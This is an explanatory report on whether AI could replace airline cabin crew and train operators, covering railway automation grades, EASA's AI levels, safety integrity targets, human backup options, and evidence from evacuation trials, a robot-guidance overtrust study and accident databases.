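# Replacing Airline Cabin Crew and Train Operators with AI: Emergency Monitoring, Human Backup and Certification

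## What cabin crew and train operators do, and how automation is graded

Airline cabin crew and train operators are responsible for passengers' safety. Proposals to replace them with artificial intelligence (AI) involve systems that drive trains and systems that monitor the inside of a vehicle and respond when something goes wrong. Driverless metros already carry passengers in many cities, but almost every passenger train on ordinary railways still has a driver. Aviation law sets a minimum number of cabin crew for each type of airliner, and machines do not count towards that minimum.

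Whether a machine could do these jobs safely depends on what the jobs involve, and passengers on an uneventful journey see only a small part of the work.

### The work of cabin crew

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, cites the EU definition of a cabin crew member: a qualified crew member, other than flight or technical crew, whom the airline assigns "to perform duties related to the safety of passengers and flight". The best-practice guide of IATA, the airlines' trade association, as reproduced in *Cabin Safety*, also excludes staff who have only non-safety duties on board. An airline that automated its drinks service would therefore still need the same crew.

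The *Cabin Crew Safety Training Manual* (2020) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, lists the crew's safety work in detail across eight phases of a flight. Before departure, the crew check the emergency equipment, search the cabin for security threats, check that bags are stowed and aisles are clear, and make sure that the people in the exit rows are able and willing to help. They also report any contamination, such as ice, that they notice on the wings. They then arm the doors, so that opening one in an emergency will inflate its slide. For take-off and landing, they strap themselves in and silently review what they would do if something went wrong. In cruise, they keep checking the lavatories, galleys and crew rest areas, and they watch the space outside the flight deck door. The list does not include serving meals, and it mentions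 service equipment only once, as something to use safely.

The manual repeats two entries under all eight phases: recognise the abnormal or emergency situation, and apply the procedure for it. A monitoring system could in principle do much of the recognising, but applying the procedure usually requires physical action.

Detecting a fire and responding to it are closely linked tasks for cabin crew. ICAO expects crew to look for the source by feeling panels for heat, noticing unusual smells, listening for crackling and spotting tripped circuit breakers. They then have to choose the right extinguisher, put on breathing equipment, perhaps use a crowbar or an axe, move passengers away and keep the pilots informed. ICAO's manual also calls for exercises in which a trainee handles an emergency alone, as if the rest of the cabin crew were incapacitated.

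Other emergencies on ICAO's list include fumes, loss of cabin pressure, a forced landing on land or water, and pilot incapacitation. Medical events and unlawful interference each have their own chapter. ICAO uses four threat levels for disruptive passengers, in rising order: suspicious or verbally threatening behaviour, physical abuse, danger to life, and an attempt to break into the flight deck.

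The captain normally orders an evacuation, but cabin crew can start one themselves if the danger is plain and the flight deck does not respond. A crew member looks through the door window for fire, water or wreckage before opening the door, checks that the slide has inflated, shouts to direct passengers to it, and turns them back if the exit becomes unusable. Annex 6, ICAO's standards for the operation of aircraft, covers the crew's emergency duties and evacuation stations, as well as the minimum number of cabin crew for each type of aeroplane.

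### The work of train operators and guards

A train operator's work starts before the train moves. Drivers run test routines, enter train data, choose the direction, operate the parking brake and carry out the final shutdown. *AutomatedTrain*, a German project by Digitale Schiene Deutschland on driverless running between sidings and stations, has to automate all of these tasks. While the train is moving, the driver controls speed, obeys signals, stops at the right point on the platform and watches the track for people, vehicles and fallen trees. When equipment fails, the driver also diagnoses the fault, talks to the control centre and tries to get the train going again.

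Guards look after the doors, check that nobody is caught in them, give the signal to start, answer passenger alarms and deal with illness and disorder. They also check tickets and advise on connections, but this is service work. If passengers have to leave a train between stations, the driver or guard must first make sure that other trains have stopped and any live rail is off, because stepping down onto the track can be more dangerous than staying in the carriage.

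Many trains already run without a guard, and the driver closes the doors with the help of mirrors or cameras. Removing the driver from those trains would leave no staff on board.

### Grades of automation on railways

Railways use a grade of automation (GoA) to describe how much of this work a system has taken over. The scale comes from IEC 62290, an international standard for urban railways. Understanding it requires distinguishing between two types of equipment. Automatic train protection keeps trains a safe distance apart and enforces speed limits, whether a person or a machine is driving. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, accelerating, braking and stopping at platforms within the limits that train protection sets. If ATO goes too fast, train protection applies the brakes.

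| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart and within speed limits | Driver, by sight | Driver, with train protection | Train protection | Train protection | Train protection |
| Accelerating and braking | Driver | Driver | ATO | ATO | ATO |
| Avoiding people and objects on the track | Driver | Driver | Driver | Closed guideway or detection system | Closed guideway or detection system |
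| Doors and departure | Driver or guard | Driver or guard | Driver or guard | Attendant, on some lines the system | System |
| Faults and emergencies | Driver or guard | Driver or guard | Driver or guard | Attendant | System and control-centre staff |

A GoA2 train drives itself between stations while a driver watches the track. At GoA3, nobody has to watch the track, so the remaining member of staff, the attendant, can walk among the passengers. GoA4 has no attendant. EU-Rail, the European Union's railway research partnership, defines it as fully unattended operation, from setting the train in motion to working the doors, including during disruptions. The attendant did most of their safety work during disruptions.

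The grade does not show where the responsible person is, so a train with an empty cab can be graded as low as GoA1 or as high as GoA4. In a demonstration in September 2025, staff in Utrecht operated a train 120 kilometres away, on the line between Enschede and Hengelo. EU-Rail classed the remote driving as GoA1, because a person was still driving, and classed only the autonomous movements as GoA4.

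### EASA's levels of AI

Aviation has no such scale for the cabin. The nearest thing to it is a set of levels that EASA applies to AI of any kind in aviation. EASA (2026) set them out in a paper for an ICAO regional conference in Kuala Lumpur in September:

- Level 0: AI gathers and analyses information, without direct interaction with an end user and without a link to any decision.
- Level 1: AI helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide.
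- Level 2: AI takes decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight.
- Level 3: AI carries out operations with limited or no human intervention in real time.

An earlier EASA concept paper, issued in March 2024, has no Level 0 but divides the other levels more finely. At Level 1 the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the person keeps full oversight, can override the system at any time and remains accountable. The division of tasks is fixed in advance at Level 2A, while at Level 2B the person and the system can redistribute tasks as the situation changes. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely at Level 3A and no human supervision at Level 3B.

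EASA's levels can be applied fairly easily to the cabin, although its worked example concerns a pilot in a descent. A camera that alerts the crew to smoke in a galley would be Level 1. A system that also cut power to the galley, but allowed the crew to switch it back on, would be Level 2. A system that ordered an evacuation and chose the exits, with no crew in the cabin, would be Level 3.

An airline might try to keep that last system at Level 2 on paper by naming the pilots as its overseers, but the pilots sit behind a locked door, and in an emergency they have an aircraft to land. EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Replacing the whole cabin crew is therefore a Level 3 proposal in substance, and the guidance for Level 3 is the newest. EASA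 explored that level in a draft that it published in June and opened to comment until 12 August. The draft covers operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present".

A railway's grade of automation depends on which functions staff no longer perform, regardless of the technology used. EASA's levels apply to AI, and the 2024 paper excludes rule-based algorithms that are already certified. A metro can therefore reach GoA4 without using anything that EASA's levels cover.

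### Rule-based signalling and machine-learned perception

Most driverless metros are of this kind. Their safety depends on signalling that follows written rules and on track that people and vehicles cannot easily reach.

The central rule of train protection is that a train must always be able to stop within the distance it is allowed to travel. If that distance is *d* metres and the brakes can be relied on for a deceleration of *b*, the train's speed must never exceed √(2*bd*), leaving aside reaction time and gradients. With 200 metres left and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. Train protection recalculates this limit continuously and brakes if the train exceeds it. It needs data on the train's position, its speed and how far the track ahead is clear of other trains, but it does not need to recognise objects.

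Such a system would hit a person on the track. Metro builders replace the driver's lookout by keeping people off the track with tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors, and in some places with simple sensors at the platform edge.

Engineers can also check written rules to a very demanding standard. Railways use safety integrity levels (SIL), each of which sets a tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour for one function. At SIL 4, the highest, the rate must be below one in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the driverless Copenhagen Metro, speed control and interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting routes) are at SIL 4, and door management is at SIL 3, where the tolerable rate is ten times higher.

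The same paper states that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. Its authors all work for Alstom, a train manufacturer that would gain from wider use of AI, so they have little reason to understate its progress. They write that AI models are typically designed to reach an accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent, far below what the SIL scale requires.

That comparison is rough, since accuracy counts errors per case and a SIL counts dangerous failures per hour. In a hypothetical example, if a train met an obstacle once in 1,000 hours and its perception system missed one obstacle in 100, it would have a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, which is just outside even SIL 1. To reach SIL 4, it could miss no more than one in 100,000. A camera captures the same obstacle many times as the train approaches, which helps, but fog or glare can spoil all of those images together.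 Human drivers are not assigned a SIL.

The error rate is not the only difficulty. A programmer can trace why a rule-based system braked, but a machine-learned system gets its behaviour from training examples, and EASA's 2024 paper notes that this opaqueness makes it harder to verify than rule-based software. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that the only safe way at present to trust an explanation of a model's decision is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a decision tree, but nobody has a model that simple that can detect a child on a level crossing at dusk.

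Trains on open track need that ability. The German project keeps rule-based protection as its foundation, using Level 2 of the European Train Control System, which uses radio to set how far each train may go. It adds sensors and software that have to detect objects, work out whether they are in the train's path and choose a response. The labelled recordings that Digitale Schiene Deutschland offers developers cover people, prams, wheelchairs, animals, road vehicles, flames and smoke, among other things, which suggests how broad the task is. According to the project, there is not yet an approved, functionally safe method for interpreting such scenes on a railway, or a certified on-board computer on the market to run one. On the project's test train in the Stuttgart suburban network, the obstacle detection only collects data, and the driver remains responsible for the safety of the track.

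An aircraft cabin is more like open track than a metro tunnel, because barriers cannot keep out a heart attack, a fight or a battery fire in a passenger's bag. Simple devices can detect some cabin hazards, and lavatories have long had smoke detectors. But a system that is to notice the full range of hazards must interpret images and sounds that no one can list in advance. A driverless metro's good safety record reflects its signalling and barriers, so it is very weak evidence of how well learned perception would work on a rural line or in an aircraft cabin.

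### What happens when the system fails

A system's safe state is the condition it moves to when it can no longer do its job. For a train, this is normally a standstill. If the radio link drops or the train can no longer determine its position, train protection applies the brakes, and in most places the passengers are then out of immediate danger.

If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually better for it to continue to the next station, where there are stairs and firefighters can get in. Stopping between stations leaves passengers in the smoke, with a narrow walkway as their way out. An automated train therefore has to distinguish a fire from an obstacle, because the correct response to an obstacle can be the wrong one for a fire. Even without a fire, passengers stuck in a hot, dark carriage during a long stop may force the doors and climb down onto the track.

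An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so someone in the cabin must fight a fire until the aircraft reaches a runway, which may take several minutes near an airport and well over an hour above an ocean. ICAO recommends that each set of crew breathing equipment supply at least fifteen minutes of oxygen. Evacuation begins once the aircraft has stopped, and the certification test allows 90 seconds for it. The flight systems may therefore have worked correctly throughout the flight before the cabin crew begin the hardest part of their work.

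### Three forms of human backup

No automated system can deal with every failure, so somebody has to be ready to step in. That person may be on board, travel to the vehicle, or watch it from a control centre.

A person on board can act within seconds, smell smoke, lift a casualty and open a jammed door. The attendant on a GoA3 train is one example and a reduced cabin crew would be another, and neither has to drive or fly. However, a person working alone may be hurt in the same accident as the passengers, or be at the far end of a long train when it happens.

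Mobile staff wait at stations or depots and travel to a vehicle in trouble. They may arrive within minutes on a metro with stations a kilometre apart, but could take far longer on a rural line. No one can join an aircraft in flight. Airport firefighters are the closest equivalent, but they can help only once the aircraft is on the ground.

A remote supervisor monitors vehicles through cameras and data links, speaks to passengers over the loudspeakers and may be able to stop or drive a train. One supervisor can look after many vehicles, which accounts for most of the staff savings. This is also a risk, because a power failure can strand a dozen trains at once and all their passengers will call the same desk. Remote supervision depends on the data link and on cameras that can still provide a usable picture through smoke.

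On GoA4 metros, a remote supervisor can talk to passengers while mobile staff travel to the train. Staff cannot reach an aircraft in flight. A supervisor on the ground could watch the cabin and give instructions, but any physical help before landing would have to come from the pilots, any remaining cabin crew, or the passengers.

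## Evacuation trials with and without cabin crew

Evacuation is the easiest part of the cabin crew's work to test by experiment. Researchers can fill a mock cabin with volunteers, order them out and time them. In a few trials no crew helped, and these give a rough idea of what passengers would lose if an airline removed the crew without replacing them.

### The Cranfield trials

In 1985 a Boeing 737 caught fire during take-off at Manchester and 55 people died, although there was no crash impact. The same type had passed its evacuation demonstration in 1970 with 15 seconds to spare. *Evacuation Commands for Optimal Passenger Management* (Thomas, O'Ferrall and Caird-Daley, 2006) describes how investigators and regulators then commissioned Cranfield University in England to study how passengers behave when they are desperate to get out. The researchers could not use real fire or toxic smoke,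 so they encouraged volunteers to hurry by paying £5 on the spot to those who got out among the first half, or the first three-quarters in some later trials.

In 1994 Helen Muir and Ann Cobbett of Cranfield used this method to test the effect of cabin crew. The UK Civil Aviation Authority and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for the work. Volunteers in a 60-seat simulator of a Boeing 737 cabin were told to undo their seat belts and get out, and left by slide. Some groups had two assertive crew members, some had one, some had two non-assertive crew members, and some had none. Learmount, writing in *Flight International*, gave the average times for the first 75 per cent of passengers to leave through a single door. The savings in the right-hand column are calculated from his figures.

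| Crew | Average time | Time saved compared with no crew |
|---|---|---|
| Two assertive | 57.97 s | 21.71 s (27%) |
| One assertive | 63.20 s | 16.48 s (21%) |
| Two non-assertive | 76.59 s | 3.09 s (4%) |
| None | 79.68 s | – |

Groups without crew took about 37 per cent longer than groups with two assertive crew members. With two assertive crew members, the first 75 per cent of passengers got out in 58 seconds. If all 60 seats were full, that was 45 people, and about 33 would have got out in the same time at the slower rate.

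One assertive crew member alone achieved three-quarters of the saving, and a second saved another 5 seconds. Two passive crew members were hardly better than none, so the benefit evidently came from what the crew did rather than from their presence.

Muir and Cobbett also ran a "collaborative" version, in which every volunteer would earn a bonus if the whole cabin was empty within 90 seconds. Assertive crew again did best, and two did better than one. But the evacuation took longer with passive crew than with no crew. Passive crew may have taken up space near the door, or people may have waited for instructions that the crew gave too gently.

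These results rest on fewer independent observations than there were volunteers. Muir, Mitis and colleagues (2001), in *The Development of a Behavioural Rating Tool for Use in Passenger Evacuation*, list 1,307 participants in 24 groups. Each group did four evacuations, two under each bonus scheme. An even split would put six groups in each crew condition. People in a group queue behind each other, so the fair comparison is between groups. With only six groups per condition, a 3-second gap could easily be chance, though a 22-second gap is much harder to dismiss. Muir reports in the proceedings of the FAA's *International Conference on Cabin Safety Research* (1996) that the gain from assertive crew was significant under both bonus schemes, but gives neither a test statistic nor the spread of the times.

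The condition without crew was also easier than a real evacuation without crew would be. Thomas and colleagues report that in this condition the crew left before any passengers, to imitate incapacitated crew, so the volunteers may have seen which way to go. Members of the research team also opened the exits in every run, whereas on a real aircraft without crew, a passenger or a machine would have to do the crew's work at the door. The 22 seconds therefore measure only the effect of managing the crowd, and the total time lost would probably be larger.

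### How far the volunteers resembled passengers

Cranfield accepted only fit people between 20 and 50, and one of its recruitment advertisements set a weight limit of about 76 kilograms for women and 95 for men. It also excluded people with heart disease, asthma, deafness or a fear of enclosed spaces, among other conditions. Muir acknowledged in the FAA proceedings that the research had covered only adults without physical or mental difficulties. The trials therefore provide no evidence about children, frail people or wheelchair users, who probably depend more on the crew than these volunteers did.

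Cranfield's timing method suggests the same conclusion, because it left out the slowest quarter of the cabin. The researchers stopped the clock when the last person to earn a bonus reached the ground, because they suspected that those still inside had stopped trying. This was sensible for measuring competition. But in Cranfield's first bonus trials, younger men won more than their share of the money, although the researchers had rotated the seats to give everyone an equal chance. A machine that helped the fastest passengers leave sooner could therefore score well on this measure and still fail the slowest.

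The trials also did not test how quickly people decide to move. The Cranfield team tried to measure how long volunteers took to react to the evacuation order, but gave up because nearly everyone was expecting it and reacted immediately. Passengers in a real emergency may hesitate or fail to understand what is happening, and then somebody has to get them out of their seats.

Paying participants to get out quickly had a very large effect, so the 37 per cent should be treated with caution. *Motivation and Egress Route Affect Simulated Emergency Aircraft Evacuations* (Koenig, 1996) summarises trials that the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute in Oklahoma City ran with 239 people aged 18 to 44. The institute told some groups that the fastest quarter would earn $50 each. The average time per person at the slide fell from 1.25 to 0.67 seconds, a cut of 46 per cent. At Cranfield, two assertive crew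 members cut the time by 27 per cent. The institute's researchers warned that such findings are "very susceptible" to the behaviour of individuals and to the experimental method. A different cabin, door or bonus could well have produced a different figure for the crew.

*Passenger education* (2004), a paper for a cabin safety conference in Lisbon, calls crew performance the most important determinant of evacuation speed, citing both accidents and research. Judging by the Oklahoma figures, the passengers' own urgency can matter more, at least in a simulator. An airline cannot choose how urgently its passengers behave, but it does choose and train its crew.

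### Voice, gesture and force

Muir describes the assertive crew as calling volunteers to the exits and "actively pushing them through exits as rapidly as possible", without aggression. The non-assertive crew asked people to come to the exits and touched them only when they were in danger of falling.

A loudspeaker could call out commands at every door at once, in several languages and without tiring. It would need to be loud, which engineers can arrange. In trials of a cabin water spray meant to hold back fire, passengers found the crew's commands significantly harder to hear while the spray was running.

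Muir and Cobbett's results do not show how much of the time saved came from shouting and how much from pushing, because the assertive crew did both and the non-assertive crew did neither. The non-assertive crew's polite requests saved at most 3 seconds, which suggests that a calm recorded announcement would do little. A commanding voice without pushing might save most of the 22 seconds, or very little of them. The trials did not test that condition, which would have been the closest to an automated cabin.

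Cranfield tested one simple automatic aid. Volunteers evacuated a Trident airliner full of harmless smoke, with and without sound signals beside the exits to guide them. The signals did not significantly speed up the evacuation. Muir and colleagues list 120 participants and no competitive bonus for that programme, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The signals also only marked the exits, which is much less than a voice can do by telling a particular person to turn round. Still, the trial directly tested equipment doing a small part of the crew's job, and it gives no support to the idea that sound alone is enough.

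Screens, lights or a robot's arms could replace the crew's gestures. Thomas and colleagues tested how much it matters that passengers can see the crew. Cranfield ran the trials in April 2005 with Virgin Blue Airlines and with funding from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. There were 16 evacuations with 159 people, who received no bonus for speed. Half of the evacuations took place in a simulator of a twin-aisle cabin with a partition in front of each exit. In some runs the partitions were full height and hid the crew, and in others they were half height, so passengers could see the crew from the waist up.

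With the low partitions, passengers rated it significantly easier to leave their seats and move along the aisles, and they rated the crew's gestures as more useful. The researchers had not expected evacuation times to differ much, because the crew were assertive in every run. Lowering the partition also revealed the exit, and Thomas and colleagues recognise that this gave people something to aim for. A bright display above the door might provide that part of the benefit.

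None of this visual help would work in thick smoke. Participants in the earlier smoke trials at Cranfield put a high value on what they could learn by touch. A designer planning a cabin without crew would have to consider rails and markings that people can feel, as well as cameras and screens.

Pushing passengers is the most difficult crew action to automate. In the Oklahoma trials, people got out faster onto a platform level with the door than onto a slide. They could walk straight onto the platform, but the slide required a small jump, and many people paused before it, holding up everyone behind them. Pushing may work because it shortens this pause, and a crew member can see who needs a push.

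A robot that did this would have to stand at the narrowest point of the cabin. Cranfield found that flow through the smaller floor-level doors, known as Type I exits, was best with a passage of 30 inches (76 centimetres) between the partitions in front of them. When the researchers removed one partition, people moved faster still, but the crew member lost their shelter and the stream of passengers sometimes swept them out of position. A robot would have to withstand the same stream without injuring anyone. If it broke down there, it would obstruct what might be the only usable exit.

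The safety briefing looks easier to automate. Thomas and colleagues compared a standard briefing with an active one, in which the crew had passengers point to the exits, count the rows to them and practise the brace position, and corrected their mistakes. Passengers rated the active briefing as more useful and felt more confident after it, but they did not evacuate faster. Since the extra attention from the crew made no measurable difference to evacuation times, playing the standard briefing on a screen would probably not slow evacuation much. However, the trial was small and did not include a recorded briefing.

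### Giving the right order

Loud, forceful instructions help only if they are correct. In some runs of the same 2005 trials, the crew told passengers to form two lanes while they waited for the slide, because the doors of wide-bodied aircraft are broad enough for two people at a time and two lanes normally move faster than one. Evacuations without this command were faster, although more disorganised. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the command could still be useful with a larger load, since each run had at most 40 people in a cabin built for many more. A system that gave orders by formula would need testing at realistic loads, because plausible reasoning about lanes proved wrong in these trials.

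Before the trials, Thomas and colleagues surveyed eight Australian and Asian airlines and found that they used different commands. Some airlines laid down strict procedures, while others accepted that crew might have to adapt their words to the situation. The volunteers in the trials generally had a poor understanding of why crew might ask them to do certain things in an emergency. Passengers would understand a recorded message no better. A crew member can notice their confusion and try again, but an automated system would need cameras and software able to recognise a confused passenger to do the same.

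Human crew make mistakes too. The clearest examples come from eight trials that Cranfield ran in a double-deck simulator in January and February 2003 to study how passengers use the stairs between decks. Galea, Blake and colleagues (2003) analysed the recordings in *Report on analysis conducted by FSEG of Video Footage* and found that the crew had repeatedly departed from the plan. In one trial, only the upper-deck exits were open, but a crew member sent upper-deck passengers down. Someone corrected the error after 16 seconds, by which time 32 people had gone down or started to and there was chaos at the foot of the stairs. In two other trials, only the lower exits were open, but a crew member blocked the stairs and tried to send people to an upper exit. Seven passengers in one trial and eight in the other correctly ignored the crew member and went down.

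Managing the stairs is not a normal part of cabin crew training, and the crew had received no special instructions on it, so these trials are a poor guide to how often trained crew make mistakes. Galea and colleagues also caution that there were too few runs to claim statistical significance for any result. The crew made errors because they could not see the other deck and needed to know what was happening there to redirect people well.

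This is the best argument in the trials for some automation. A system with sensors at every exit could tell the crew within a second or two which doors were open and where the queues were shortest, provided that the sensors survived and worked in smoke. The crew would still be there to shout and push. The trials give much less support for removing the crew, because identifying the right exits does not by itself get a frightened crowd to move towards them.

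### Whether people obey a machine

People gave the orders in all of these cabin trials, so the trials cannot show whether passengers would take orders from a machine. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) offers evidence from an office building, where a robot guided people to a room before researchers staged a fire. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes the procedure in more detail. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Once participants were in the right room with the door shut, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot lit up in the smoke, pointing to an exit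 at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the researchers made the robot's failings more obvious by telling some people that it had broken down and having it point others to a dark room with no visible way out. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

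This result is encouraging for automation, but only on the narrow question of obedience. People under pressure did not refuse to follow a machine, and the researchers had expected much more distrust. But the sample was small. Even if one person in nine would refuse, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 26 people would comply. On a full aircraft, that refusal rate could leave 20 people standing in the aisle.

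The greater worry is that passengers may obey the machine when it is wrong. At Cranfield a few passengers overruled a mistaken crew member because they could see that the stairs were the way out. Robinette's participants followed the robot away from a marked exit they had seen on their way in. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but designers could not rely on passengers to notice and turn back if a system sent them towards a blocked exit or a fire. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. If so, passengers' willingness to obey is a reason to require a very low error rate from the system that directs them.

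Most of the Georgia Tech Research Institute's 42 volunteers were students. They walked along a corridor, with no slide to jump onto and no strangers queuing behind them. Robinette and colleagues measured whether people followed the robot, but did not compare their speed with that of people with a human guide.

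## What accident records show about cabin crew in evacuations

Accident records cover fires, injuries and jammed doors, which volunteers in a simulator don't face. But much of the detail comes from survivors' memories, and no two accidents differ only in the number of crew.

Researchers at the University of Greenwich, supported by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, built the Aircraft Accident Statistics and Knowledge database (AASK) to make such records comparable. *A Database to Record Human Experience of Evacuation in Aviation Accidents* (Galea, Finney and colleagues, 2008) describes its fourth version, which covers 105 accidents between April 1977 and September 1999. It contains records of 1,917 surviving passengers and 338 people who died, along with 155 cabin crew interviews. Accident investigators in Britain, the United States and Australia supplied the material, which ranged from short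 summaries to boxes of individual accounts.

### Evacuation efficiency in six accidents

Galea and colleagues wanted to know whether evacuations go better when more cabin crew are able to work. For each accident, they calculated an "evacuation efficiency", which is the average distance from passengers' seats to the nearest usable exit divided by the average distance they actually travelled, both counted in seat rows. If passengers sat three rows from the nearest usable exit on average and walked six, the efficiency was 50 per cent. The researchers used this ratio rather than distance walked alone because people on a large aircraft walk further whatever the crew do.

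The researchers left out aircraft with fewer than 30 seats, aircraft whose fuselage had broken open, flights less than half full and accidents in which fewer than half the passengers had replied. That left six accidents, all on single-aisle aircraft, with records of which exits 247 passengers used. One of the six aircraft, the DC-9-32, was only 41 per cent full, despite the half-full rule.

| Aircraft and place | Passengers | Cabin crew aboard | Working cabin crew | Passengers per working crew member | Efficiency | Passenger deaths |
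|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saab 340B, Louisiana, 1994 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 34% | 0 |
| DC-9-20, Detroit, 1990 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 43% | 7 |
| Boeing 737-236, Manchester, 1985 | 131 | 4 | 2 | 66 | 58% | 53 |
| DC-9-32, Cincinnati, 1983 | 41 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 68% | 23 |
| Boeing 737-300, Los Angeles, 1991 | 83 | 4 | 3 | 28 | 91% | 20 |
| Boeing 727-223, Chicago, 1998 | 116 | 3 | 3 | 39 | 96% | 0 |

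Efficiency rises with the number of working crew in every case, by about 27 percentage points for each additional crew member. The correlation is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Efficiency has practically no correlation with the number of passengers per working crew member. Galea and colleagues give a figure of 0.009, and the rounded figures in the table give about 0.02.

The Saab had the fewest passengers per crew member and the worst efficiency. Its efficiency may have been poor because a crew member can guide people in only one place at a time, however few passengers there are. Dell (2019), in *Passenger planes need enough cabin crew to operate all the exits*, similarly argues that one crew member could not operate two exits while panicking passengers pressed to get out. If this is right, a machine at every door could in principle provide the missing coverage, provided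 it could do the crew's work there.

### How much the six accidents prove

The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Randomly assigning the six crew numbers to the accidents would match the order of the efficiencies this closely only once in 90 attempts. Other differences between the accidents are harder to rule out as explanations. The two aircraft with one working crew member were also the smallest, and the correlation between efficiency and number of seats in the same data is 0.86. The flight with the best efficiency score also had no fire.

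A severe accident can also disable the crew and disorient the passengers at the same time. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Passenger Aeroplanes* compares the Manchester fire with a similar one at Calgary in 1984, also on a Boeing 737-200. All three cabin crew at Calgary could work and all 114 passengers survived, whereas two of the four cabin crew at Manchester died in the fire and only the other two could work. Wind had blown the Manchester flames against the fuselage, so the loss of crew was partly a result of how severe the fire was.

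The result also depends on a judgement about one crew member at Los Angeles, who was seriously injured. Under the researchers' usual rule, this person would not have counted as working. But they read the crew's accounts, found that this person had taken an active part, and counted three working crew rather than two. That seems reasonable, but with two the correlation would fall to 0.89.

Galea and colleagues then relaxed their criteria to include 17 accidents, four of them on wide-bodied aircraft. The pattern held for single-aisle aircraft, but on wide-bodied ones more working crew seemed to go with lower efficiency. The researchers think this is because crew sent more passengers past their nearest exit, but they call all these observations tentative.

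The efficiency measure is flawed because it counts every detour as waste. *This Way Out* (Darby, 2008) reports that 85 per cent of passengers in the database used their nearest available exit. Of those who did not, 125 said they were following crew instructions, the most common reason given. When a crew member sends passengers away from a long queue, the measured efficiency of the evacuation falls, even though the detour may save their lives.

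Redirecting more passengers to other exits might have helped at Los Angeles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) study *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Airplanes* (2000) reports that 19 passengers died there from smoke inhalation. Ten of them had been queuing for the right overwing exit, where one passenger was slow to open the hatch and two others scuffled. Those ten may well have chosen the nearest exit. The accident scored 91 per cent for efficiency but killed 20 passengers, while everyone survived the Saab accident, which scored 34 per cent.

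Evacuation time can also be a misleading measure. When an Aeroflot Sukhoi Superjet burned at Moscow in 2019, the airline said the evacuation took 55 seconds, less than the 90 that certification allows, but at least 41 of the 78 people on board died, according to the early press reports that Dell used.

The database also contains far more about how survivors moved than about how those who died moved. The Cincinnati accident is an exception because investigators recorded where 22 of the 23 victims had been sitting and where their bodies lay. Fire had broken out in flight, and the crew had moved passengers forward, away from it. Fourteen of the victims had never left their seats. Two others had gone past the overwing exits and died further back.

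Efficiency does not account for people who never start moving toward an exit, but they may need the crew most. A camera or seat sensor might detect them if it could work in smoke, but someone would still have to rouse them or pull them out.

All six flights had at least one working crew member. Extending the straight line to zero working crew gives an efficiency of 10 per cent, meaning that passengers would walk ten times as far as necessary. This is hardly possible on a short aircraft, so the line cannot predict what would happen without crew.

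Very small airliners fly without cabin crew. One of them, a Beechcraft 1900, collided with another aircraft at Quincy, Illinois, in 1996. According to the NTSB, all 12 people on board survived the impact but died from smoke and fumes. The captain, in the cockpit, asked two pilots on the ground to open the door, but they could not. The NTSB found that the door's operating instructions were inadequate for an emergency. A trained crew member in the cabin might have opened the door, unless it was jammed.

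### Failed doors, failed slides and injured crew

Equipment often fails in these accidents. Cabin crew had problems with 31 of the 174 exits they tried to open in the AASK accidents (18 per cent) and with 20 of the 137 slides they deployed or tried to deploy (15 per cent).

Fire, water and damage put other exits out of use. Galea and colleagues examined 42 emergency evacuations and found that in a third of them fewer than half the exits were available. In 23 of the 42, a whole section of the cabin had no usable exit. The certification test normally provides one exit from each pair, but the usable exits were all on one side of the aircraft in only three of the 42 accidents. Passengers therefore cannot know in advance which exits will work, and somebody has to find out and tell them.

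Sensors at the exits could pass on that information, as they could have in Cranfield's double-deck trials. However, a powered door can jam, like a manual one, and an untrained passenger would then have to force it open.

Crashes can also disable the crew. In 87 accidents for which Galea and colleagues had staffing figures, 22 cabin crew were killed or too badly injured to work. After an MD-82 carrying 139 passengers crashed at Little Rock in 1999, only one of its four cabin crew was uninjured. Equipment spread along the cabin would be less affected by losing one or two units than a crew of four would be by losing one or two members. But the same impact can cut power and data cables, and a system controlled from one computer could fail at every door at once.

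If only one trained person remained on board to supervise the automation, passengers in the worst accidents might lose both.

### The NTSB and FAA reviews

The NTSB study was the first to investigate evacuations as they occurred, under a plan made in advance. Earlier researchers had relied on files from serious accidents and often ignored evacuations that went well. The NTSB examined 46 evacuations between September 1997 and June 1999, involving 2,651 passengers and 18 types of aircraft. For 30 of them, it gathered airline manuals and sent questionnaires to crews, firefighters and passengers. Of the 1,043 passengers contacted, 457 replied.

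The study avoided some of the bias towards disasters but covered few real emergencies. Galea and colleagues added the 46 cases to AASK, so the two sources overlap, and classed 45 of them as precautionary, meaning there was no immediate threat to life. In such evacuations, crew may tell passengers to sit down before sliding, or send everyone to a single exit. These cases are useful for finding faults in equipment and procedures, but they provide little evidence of how many people would have died without the crew.

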